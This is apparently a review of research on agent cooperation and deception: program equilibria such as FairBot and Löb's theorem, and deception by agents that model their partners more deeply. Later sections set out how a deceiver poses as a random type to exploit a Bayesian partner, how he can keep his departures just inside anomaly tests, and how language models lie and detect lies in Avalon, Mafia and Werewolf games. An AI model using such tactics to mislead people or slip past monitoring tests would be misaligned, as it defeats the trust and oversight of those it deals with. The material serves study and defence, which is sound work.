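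The Bayesian Reciprocator played in a simulated population in which players with higher payoffs became more common over the generations. Each decision was new, with randomly drawn options and payoffs, so no player could rely on a rule made for one game. The Bayesian Reciprocator quickly recognised selfish partners, but took longer to tell altruists from other Bayesian Reciprocators, since both usually give. Over a range of game lengths and error rates, it grew to more than half of the population, and average payoffs were higher where it was more common. Cooperation also emerged when players met only once but others could watch. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted fixed rules such as tit-for-tat and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions, including more frequent mistakes.

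The selfish players in these simulations are easy to identify because they maximise their payoff from the current decision, so they give only by mistake. A selfish agent that planned ahead could pay 1 several times to look like a reciprocator, then defect once someone trusted it with $100,000. Its earlier behaviour would give Ben no reason to suspect it.

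## Programs that read each other's code and cooperate

An agent's code can be better evidence of what it will do than its past behaviour, if the other agent can work out how the code will behave. In a program game, Ann and Ben each submit a program. Each program receives the other's code and then chooses its player's move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same.

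The game in this section is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the cooperator scores 0.

Ann could submit a program that runs Ben's program against her own and copies its move. But if Ben does the same, each run starts another and neither program ever finishes. Having both programs defect after a time limit makes them stop, but the result is mutual defection.

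### Cooperating only with a copy

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that compares its own code with the other player's, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. It does not need to predict what the other program will do. If both players submit it, each gets 2. If Ben switches to anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what the others cannot stop them from getting.

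Comparing code takes almost no computation, but the equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy contains an extra comment or is written in a different programming language.

### Searching for a proof

FairBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues published in 2014, bases its choice on what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. If the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

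Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this is harder to see. Each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to require a proof that the other will find a proof, and so on. Critch writes that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got the answer wrong at first, or gave an invalid argument for it. The FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

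Let P be the statement "the two FairBots cooperate with each other". If P is provable, the FairBots will find a proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so the FairBots cooperate.

The proof of the theorem is sound, though the reasoning seems circular. It uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "If this sentence is provable, the FairBots cooperate."

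1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the system can also prove that Ψ is provable.
2. From Ψ and the fact that Ψ is provable, the system can prove that the FairBots cooperate.
3. If the system can prove that, the FairBots find the proof and cooperate.
4. So if Ψ is provable, the FairBots cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ says, so steps 1 to 3 are a proof of Ψ.
5. Ψ is therefore provable, and the FairBots cooperate.

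### How long the proof has to be

The original FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so no computer can run it. Critch's version searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. This limit could invalidate the argument, because step 1 checks a proof inside the proof system, and the resulting longer proof might exceed *k* characters.

Critch proves a bounded version of Löb's theorem that deals with this. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about programs with limit *k*, and suppose the system can prove, for every *k*,

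$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k) \to p(k)$$

which means "if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true". Then the system can prove *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold, provided that *f*(*k*) grows fast enough. How fast depends on how much longer a proof becomes when the system checks it internally. If the length grows only in proportion, *f*(*k*) just has to grow faster than the logarithm of *k*. For two FairBots *f*(*k*) is *k* itself, which grows far faster.

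The logarithm appears because most of the proof is the same for every *k*. Only the number *k* changes, and it takes about log *k* digits to write. Raising the limit from a million characters to a billion gives FairBot a thousand times more room but makes *k* only 10 binary digits longer. The proof must fit once the limit is large enough, though the theorem does not give a figure.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a weaker assumption about checking is enough. In its proof system, checking a proof internally may raise the length to about the 16th power. The argument still works because it only checks proofs that are extremely short compared with *k*. The results are written in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

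The two programs don't need the same code or the same limit. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if their limits are large enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program's limit also has to grow with the length of the other's code.

A short proof may still be hard to find. The agents in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) search for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues say that both programs would finish in a fraction of a second if they tried the right proof first, and they conjecture that FairBots with a better search method could run on an ordinary computer. But a proof prepared in advance becomes less useful the more the two programs may differ.

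### Surprises and open problems

Critch and colleagues compare FairBot with its mirror image, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two CUPODs with large proof-search limits defect against each other, even though CUPOD gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. A proof that they will defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen to human institutions that cooperate only because they know little about each other. They advise institutions to adopt FairBot's policy before letting others see how they make decisions.

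They also listed ten open problems, of which Duclaux and colleagues have settled three. One was what happens when FairBot meets CUPOD. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program turns it into the other. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system in which the same swap turns any proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

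The second problem concerned a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues thought it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but with a large enough limit it defects against everyone, so FairBot defects against it. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that the program will defect therefore also proves the statement the program is looking for, whatever the opponent does, which makes its defection self-fulfilling.

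The third was whether PrudentBot has a version with limited computation. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. It therefore exploits CooperateBot, which FairBot never does. Duclaux and colleagues built a limited version, but no one knows whether it cooperates with FairBot, or even with a copy of itself. To cooperate with FairBot, it must prove that FairBot's proof search fails against DefectBot. Logicians do not know whether a proof that no proof of up to *k* characters exists must itself be longer than *k* characters.

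### Simulating with a small chance of stopping

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution returns to simulation. His "grounded" FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, the simulations continue until a program cooperates outright. Each program above it in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

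The chance of exactly *n* nested calls is $(1-\varepsilon)^n\varepsilon$, so the expected number is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} n\,(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\varepsilon = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

When ε is 0.1, each player's program makes 9 nested calls on average, and it makes more than 50 in only about one game in 200. When ε is 0.01, the average is 99.

Ann saves computation by choosing a larger ε, but this also makes defection more attractive. DefectBot gets 3 when her program cooperates outright and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2ε. This is no more than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most one half. When ε is one half, her program needs only one nested call on average, but it earns 0.5 against DefectBot instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting.

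*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the grounded FairBot and the proof-based one also cooperate with each other. The grounded program either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program's move, so it cooperates if the proof-based program does. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would therefore make both cooperate, and Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists. Tennenholtz's program defects against both FairBots.

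### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

Simulation works even on programs too complicated to prove anything about, such as large neural networks. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Oesterheld's method fails if three players all simulate each other. Each program runs two others, so the chain of simulations becomes a branching tree. With ε at 0.1, each program starts 1.8 new simulations on average, and the process has a one in nine chance of ever stopping.

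In their solution, each program sets in advance how many earlier "rounds" it will simulate. It reads a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε, and counts the entries before it. It runs the programs for those rounds with the start of the list removed, so they simulate fewer rounds themselves. In effect the programs play an imaginary repeated game, like the players in the joint simulations described earlier. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so a program that stores its results avoids an exponential amount of work.

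If all programs read the same random list, they can sustain any outcome the players could reach by coordinating, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on them. If the programs read separate lists, they can't sustain some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates sharing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, and the first pirate always gets the first chance to do so. If at least two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9.

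Suppose the first pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, and bases this choice on the random numbers so that all the simulations one opponent runs show the same move. Each opponent sees a defection only three quarters of the time. Because the opponents use separate lists of random numbers, they both hire a lawyer only nine sixteenths of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they punish by defecting instead, the average is still about 10.66, so the first pirate gains by cheating either way. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here without a shared list. It is not yet known exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain.

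Running a second simulation is sometimes enough to make it best for an agent to always cooperate. Suppose Ann has $3 and can send it to Ben. The money doubles to $6 if she sends it, and Ben can keep everything or return $4. If Ann simulates Ben once and sends the money only if he returns $4 in the simulation, he does best to return $4 three quarters of the time. He then averages 0.75 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6) = $2.25, compared with $2 if he always returns $4. If she requires him to return $4 in two independent simulations, the same policy earns him only about $1.69, and always returning $4 is his best choice.

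### When modelling has a price

Suppose now that programs pay for the reasoning they do. Each loses ε, which is now a price, for every layer of proof it uses. CooperateBot and DefectBot use none and FairBot uses one. PrudentBot uses two, because it has to reason about whether another program's search for a proof will fail. Assume the versions with unlimited computation, in which PrudentBot does cooperate with FairBot and with itself. The payoffs to the program in each row are:

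| | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 − ε | 2 − ε | 2 − ε | 1 − ε |
| PrudentBot | 3 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 2 − 2ε | 1 − 2ε |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, however small ε is. If Ben submits FairBot, Ann can switch to CooperateBot, still get his cooperation and save ε. But Ben's best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and Ann's best reply to DefectBot is also DefectBot. If neither player can randomize among these four programs, mutual DefectBot is the only equilibrium.

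Cooperation survives if the players randomise. Let *c*, *f* and *p* be the probabilities of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, which add up to 1. Against this mixture, CooperateBot earns 2(*c* + *f*) = 2 − 2*p*, FairBot earns 2 − ε and PrudentBot earns 2 + *c* − 2ε. All three must earn the same, so

$$p = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}, \qquad c = \varepsilon, \qquad f = 1 - \frac{3\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Each player earns 2 − ε, the same as each of two FairBots playing each other. DefectBot would earn 1 + 2ε, which is less if ε is below one third. With ε at 0.1, the mixture is 10 per cent CooperateBot, 85 per cent FairBot and 5 per cent PrudentBot. Each player earns 1.9, while DefectBot would earn 1.2.

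CooperateBot uses less computation than FairBot because it cooperates without checking its opponent's code, leaving FairBot to deter defectors. PrudentBot limits this free-riding by defecting against CooperateBot, and the extra payoff it gains makes up for the computation its second layer of reasoning requires.

No other program that reasons with proofs in this way can beat the mixture. PrudentBot already gets the best possible outcome against all three programs, so a program that uses more computation cannot improve on it. One that uses less would have to cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot using a single layer of proof, which is not enough to tell them apart. If the proof system were inconsistent, it could prove anything, and FairBot would cooperate with everyone, as CooperateBot does. A program needs a second layer of proof to rule this out.

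The result does not depend on the unrealistic assumption that each layer reduces a program's payoff by the same amount. If running FairBot reduces the payoff by *a* and running PrudentBot reduces it by *b*, the same calculation gives *c* = *b* − *a* and *p* = *a*/2, and everyone earns 2 − *a*. Among these four programs, this is an equilibrium as long as 2*b* − *a* is less than 1. Within this range, increasing *b* therefore doesn't lower anyone's payoff, because the mixture contains more CooperateBots for PrudentBot to exploit.

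### What happens in a population

The mixture is unstable in a population where more successful programs multiply faster. After a small disturbance, the shares of the three programs spiral slowly away from the equilibrium. When ε is 0.1, the disturbance grows by roughly a fifth on each cycle.

In simulations with a small penalty, almost every starting mix of the four programs leads to a large cycle in which FairBots make up nearly the whole population most of the time. CooperateBots slowly spread because they avoid the penalty, and PrudentBots then multiply by exploiting them. Once few CooperateBots are left, FairBots, which have a smaller penalty, replace the PrudentBots. DefectBots stay rare because they earn more than PrudentBots only if FairBots and PrudentBots together make up less than 2ε of the population. A population that starts with almost nothing but DefectBots stays that way,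 but the range of starting mixes with this outcome shrinks as the penalty falls.

In another simulation, newcomers joined one at a time and chose whichever program did best against those already present. None chose DefectBot unless the population started with very few FairBots or PrudentBots.

The large cycle has appeared only in simulations. Also, nobody has proved that mutual DefectBot remains the only equilibrium without randomisation when players can submit more complicated proof-based programs.

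A bigger doubt is whether the version of PrudentBot with limited computation can cooperate with FairBot or with its own copy. If it can't, it makes the same moves as DefectBot against all four programs but uses more computation, so nobody should use it. The players could still cooperate most of the time by choosing CooperateBot with probability ½ − ε, FairBot with probability ½ and DefectBot with probability ε, which earns each of them 2 − 2ε. But this mixture is unstable too, and a population that moves away from it tends to end in universal defection.

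### The value and cost of being easy to analyse

FairBot cooperates only with programs that it can verify will cooperate in return. Critch and colleagues note that a program written in "spaghetti code" gets no reward for cooperating if FairBot cannot analyse it. Writing clear code can therefore be a way for a program's designer to commit it to cooperating.

Suppose the cost of analysis depends on the program being analysed, which the model above leaves out. Ben gains 1 when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection, so he will not analyse Ann's program if that costs him more than 1. If the analysis costs 1.2, he defects without doing it and each gets 1. If Ann simplifies her program so that the analysis costs 0.2, he gets 1.8 and she gets 2, before any costs of her own. She should simplify it if doing so costs her less than 1.

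The main drawback of a simpler program is that it may be worse at everything else. Ann could limit this by writing a short, clear routine for this one decision and leaving the rest of her program as it is. But Ben then has to be sure that the routine controls her move, and anyone who reads it can look for flaws to exploit. Ann also has to guess how Ben will read it, because code that is clear to one kind of reader may be obscure to another. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, language-model agents wrote programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it, which is very different from searching for a proof.

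Another program may still defect against a program with clear code if that program cooperates unconditionally. PrudentBot can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, but it defects because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot too. Ann's code has to show both that she will cooperate with Ben and that she would defect if he defected.

Cooperation may not require full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight programs that receive only partial information about each other, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. When programs had to be 80 per cent confident before cooperating, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 it was an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50 per cent confidence could cooperate fully at 0.14,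 while those that needed certainty required full transparency. These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved proof-length problem.

It matters which parts of her code Ann reveals, as well as how much. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other but makes a different move, the only equilibria without randomisation are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. Ann could therefore publish nearly all of her code and gain nothing if the hidden part determines whether she cooperates.

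## Detecting deception by an agent that models more deeply

When Ann cannot read the part of Ben's program that decides whether he cooperates, she has to judge him by his behaviour. If Ben models her one level more deeply than she models him, he can work out what she will conclude from each of his actions and choose the ones that mislead her. Updating her beliefs correctly does not protect her, because he can predict her updates. Alon and colleagues show how this deception works and propose a defence that does not require the victim to model more deeply.

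### Posing as a different type

The main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, Ben receives 1 unit of money and offers Ann a share of it, in multiples of 0.1. If she accepts, they split the money as he proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything that round.

Ann has depth 0, so she assumes that Ben only reacts to her. She considers three types of sender. Two are greedy, and one insists on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. Both start with offers near zero and raise them only after a refusal. The third makes random offers. Ann should refuse a greedy sender's low offers until they rise. She should accept any offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect the next one.

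Ben is in fact greedy and has depth 1. He can simulate Ann's reasoning, so he tries to make her believe that he is random:

1. He opens with a generous offer, such as 0.5. By the paper's formulas, the greedy senders on Ann's list would do this only about 1 per cent of the time, while a random sender would do it one time in 11. If Ann gave each type a probability of one third beforehand, she is now about 80 per cent sure that Ben is random.
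2. She accepts, and sees no point in refusing later offers either.
3. Ben then cuts his offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make a low offer as any other, so low offers don't rule that type out. They also fit a greedy sender, so the pose lasts only if the opening moved her beliefs far enough and he chooses his later offers with care.

In Alon and colleagues' simulations, the receiver believed throughout the game that the sender was probably random. The sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than she expected, depending on how greedy he was.

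Ann applies Bayes' rule correctly, but her list of sender types doesn't include one who chooses offers for their effect on her beliefs. In this version of the trick, Ben imitates the random type. If there were no random type, he could imitate any other type that Ann would treat in a way that suits him.

Alon and colleagues count a policy as deceptive if it meets four conditions. It rewards the deceiver at least as well as any alternative, it makes the victim favour a false belief about the deceiver's type, it leads her to act against her interests, and the deceiver models more deeply than she does. The last condition excludes many ordinary lies, such as a bluff between two poker players who both know about bluffing. But the definition covers some of Ann's own behaviour. When she faces a real depth −1 sender, she refuses offers that are better than nothing so that he will think he has to offer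 more.

### Noticing that no model fits

Ann could add a level of modelling, but so could Ben. Alon and colleagues instead let her keep her shallow model and check whether it still fits Ben's behaviour. They compare her to an ant guarding its colony against a parasite that looks like an ant. The guard can notice that the newcomer is eating instead of working without understanding the disguise.

After each round, Ann runs two tests on every type on her list:

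- **Behaviour:** She simulates 200 sequences of offers that a sender of this type might have made so far, and compresses each with gzip, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones. The type passes if the compression ratio of Ben's real sequence lies between the δ and 1 − δ percentiles of the simulated ones.
- **Reward:** She simulates how much she would have earned from this type by now. The type passes if her real total lies between the ω and 1 − ω percentiles of the simulated totals.

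Higher values make both tests stricter. At 0.1, a type passes if the real result falls within the middle 80 per cent of the simulations, and at 0.3 only if it falls within the middle 40 per cent. If a type fails once, Ann excludes it for the rest of the game. When no types are left, she concludes that she cannot model Ben and stops using her beliefs about him to choose her actions.

With three types and 12 rounds, the behaviour test needs about 7,200 simulated offers, all from types that Ann already models. She also doesn't need to work out how deeply her partner reasons, unlike the adaptive agents in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*.

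### The threat and its results

Once the tests have ruled out every type, Ann refuses all remaining offers. If she refuses an offer of 0.1, she loses 0.1 and Ben loses 0.9. The threat can deter Ben because he can simulate Ann and her tests, and knows that she will carry it out automatically. If he did not know about the tests, they could only limit the damage after he had begun to exploit her.

Alon and colleagues tried five values of δ and five of ω. The table shows Ann's average earnings per round:

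| Ann's partner | Without the tests | With the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A real random sender | 0.5 | About 0.4 at the loosest settings, much less at strict ones |
| A deceiver who insists on keeping 0.1 | 0.1 | Up to 0.2, with δ and ω both low |
| A deceiver who insists on keeping 0.5 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 only if δ and ω are both 0.1, otherwise below |

With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. Against the greedier deceiver, however, most settings leave both players with less, and the gap shrinks because the deceiver loses more than the receiver does.

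### When one side's gain is the other's loss

The defence works better in Alon and colleagues' second game, which is zero-sum. Ann now picks a row while Ben picks a column, for 12 rounds. Chance selects one of two payoff tables at the start, and in the case described here only Ann knows which. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end. Ann's payoffs are below, and Ben loses whatever she gains:

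| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose chance has selected table 1. If Ann expected Ben to choose at random, Top would be worth 2 on average and Bottom 2/3, so she would play Top. A depth-0 Ben knows this, so when he sees Top, he infers that they are using table 1 and picks Middle, and both get 0.

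A depth-1 Ann plays Bottom instead. Ben infers table 2 and picks Left, which gives her 4. In the simulations, this trick put the row player ahead by an average of about 7 points out of a possible 8.

A depth-2 Ben recognizes the trick and picks Right, which lowers Ann's payoff by 2 each round. She cannot model a partner who does this on purpose, so she attributes his choices to random error.

With the defence, Ann compares how often Ben picks each column with how often a depth-0 player would. She can't use the reward test because she doesn't see her payoffs. She notices that Ben's choices are very unlike a depth-0 player's, so she switches to Top, the row with the least bad worst case. Ben's best reply is Middle, and both get 0.

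Ann loses nothing by this response because playing Top guarantees her at least 0 against any opponent. She has no such option in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer means giving up money. An agent using this defence therefore loses the most in games where the players could gain by cooperating.

### A deceiver who knows the limits

Ben can also use his knowledge of the tests to stay just within their limits. If Ann accepts every offer, a random sender gives her 6 units on average over 12 rounds, and about 90 per cent of random senders give her at least 4.6. With ω at 0.1, Ben could give her 4.6, pass the final reward test and keep 7.4. Without the tests, he could offer 0.1 each round and keep 10.8. If Ann raises ω to 0.3, he has to give her about 5.4 to pass.

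This calculation ignores the behaviour test and the reward checks in earlier rounds. In the simulations, the deceivers varied their offers to look random and gave more than before, but they eventually failed the tests. The threat also weakens towards the end of the game, because Ben has less left to lose. In an earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) conceded that a deeper agent can manipulate the defence too, though with less freedom than before.

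If Ben imitated a random sender perfectly, Ann could not detect him, but he would gain nothing by it. To profit, he has to depart from the imitation, and the tests limit how far he can depart undetected. This limit protects Ann when deception consists of many small gains, but does little against a partner who behaves perfectly for months and then steals everything in one move.

### What false alarms cost

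Stricter tests also raise more false alarms about honest partners who behave unusually. With ω at 0.1, a genuinely random sender has about a 20 per cent chance of failing any single reward check, and Ann repeats the check every round. In the simulations, the chance that she would wrongly cut off a random sender during the game was below 50 per cent at the loosest settings and close to 100 per cent at the strictest.

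In the table of results, Ann gains at most about 0.1 per round against the less greedy deceiver, and at the loosest settings she loses about 0.1 against a random sender. These figures suggest that the tests are worth using only if such deceivers are roughly as common as random senders, or more so. The tests would be more worthwhile if the threat also deterred some deceivers, as it did with the greedier type at most settings.

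The reward test has an upper limit as well as a lower one, so a partner can also fail it by being too generous. Ann could drop the upper limit, but Alon and colleagues point out that unexpected generosity may be preparation for a betrayal. They also suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a degree of confidence, and warning the partner first if the players can communicate. Either change could reduce the damage from a false alarm, but a warning would also give a deceiver a chance to adjust.

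All of this assumes that Ann's models of ordinary senders are exactly right. If the models were slightly wrong, honest partners would fail more often. Alon and colleagues also point out that erratic partners are harder to classify, because almost anything they do could be normal for them.

### Language models as lie detectors

In a conversation, Ann has no short list of types that she can use to assign a probability to every sentence. She could ask a language model to generate examples of what an honest partner might say, but an honest partner with an unusual style might not match any of them. Most experiments instead ask language models to identify the liars in games where some players secretly work against the rest.

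Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, used a simplified version of the game Avalon with three good players and two evil ones. The evil players know who everyone is and can sabotage missions. One good player, the investigator, has to name both of them after reading the discussion and the mission results. Guessing at random would succeed one time in six. In 25 test games, the models correctly named both evil players this often:

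| Detector | Games solved out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 |
| Best version of Qwen3-8B trained for the task | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B without training | 6 or 12, depending on the prompt |

So a small model with the right training can match a much larger one. But the training helped less in games between people. In 20 such games, the trained model named both evil players 7 times, while the untrained model did so 4 or 8 times, depending on the prompt.

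The liars in the 25 test games were also easier opponents than Ben, because they did not choose their words to mislead the particular detector that would later read them. Other language models wrote the liars' lines to fit assigned tactics, and Saad and colleagues fixed the mission results in advance.

Saad and colleagues use a rule that could save computation. Their investigator considers what every player believes, but considers what a player wants others to believe only if it already strongly suspects that player. The investigator can thus use a test that needs little computation to decide when deeper modelling is worthwhile. Their results do not show how much this rule contributes to accuracy.

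Paying closer attention to a conversation can also help the liar. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, ran 14,000 games between a mafioso, a detective who knows who the mafioso is, and a villager who has to decide which of them to believe. They model the probability *p* that the mafioso wins as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d)$$

where *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* the detective's skill at revealing the truth and *v* the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If the detective is better by 1, doubling *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance of winning from 27 to 12 per cent. If the mafioso is better by 1, the same change raises it from 73 to 88 per cent. Costa and Vicente built this symmetry into the formula, but it predicted the results of pairings left out of the fitting well. It also matches the ultimatum game, where Ben exploits Ann's willingness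 to learn from what he does.

When the ten models in that experiment played as villagers, their scores ranged from 85.7 per cent correct for Grok 3 Mini to 50.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, which is no better than guessing. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was inclined to believe the detective and then voted against her. These are 2025 models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

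Honest players with something to hide attract false accusations. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Werewolf, in which werewolves hide among villagers. Two players on the villagers' side have secret roles. The seer can check one player's identity each night, and the doctor can protect one player. Other players marked about 62 per cent of the seer's statements and 61 per cent of the doctor's as deceptive, compared with 60 per cent for the werewolves and 50 per cent for ordinary villagers. Suspicion of the seer fell once the seer shared what it knew. The paper's accuracy figures are less useful because they rely on the speakers' own reports of whether they were being deceptive.

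Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, asked five language models to tell werewolves from ordinary villagers by a single statement. The models were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 70 per cent of liars and 70 per cent of honest partners, and one partner in ten is a liar. Among 100 partners, it would flag 7 liars and 27 honest ones, so about four in five accusations would be false. An agent that stopped cooperating with everyone it flagged would lose far more honest partners than dishonest ones.

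Cui and colleagues also warn that they measured differences between roles, not lies. Werewolves know who their teammates are and have different goals, so they may talk differently even when telling the truth. Some of the differences are fragile. The werewolves' language seemed more emotional, but this depended almost entirely on how often they used the Chinese word for "too", which a werewolf that knew this could avoid.

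Some evidence suggests that more capable models can exploit weaker ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an older experiment in which killers played by GPT-4 got away with their crimes more often than killers played by smaller models. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker agents with a lasting memory modelled their opponents and departed from standard play to exploit them. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) found that a detector was worse at identifying the mafia in games played by GPT-4o than in games played by people. These results don't show that modelling depth caused the differences, because the players also differed in other ways, such as how fluently they wrote.

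More reasoning does not always help the defender either. In *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), more capable models playing the doctor were worse at predicting whom the werewolves would attack. The paper suggests that GPT-4.1 thought too hard about decoys, while a Llama model did better by simply protecting the innocent player who attracted the most suspicion. GPT-4.1 still won the most games overall.

A program can also do part of the reasoning. The Avalon agent in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for conversation and a separate probabilistic model to infer who is on which side. It won 67 per cent of its games against people. Alon and colleagues' tests need a similar explicit model, because they have to simulate what each type of player would normally do.
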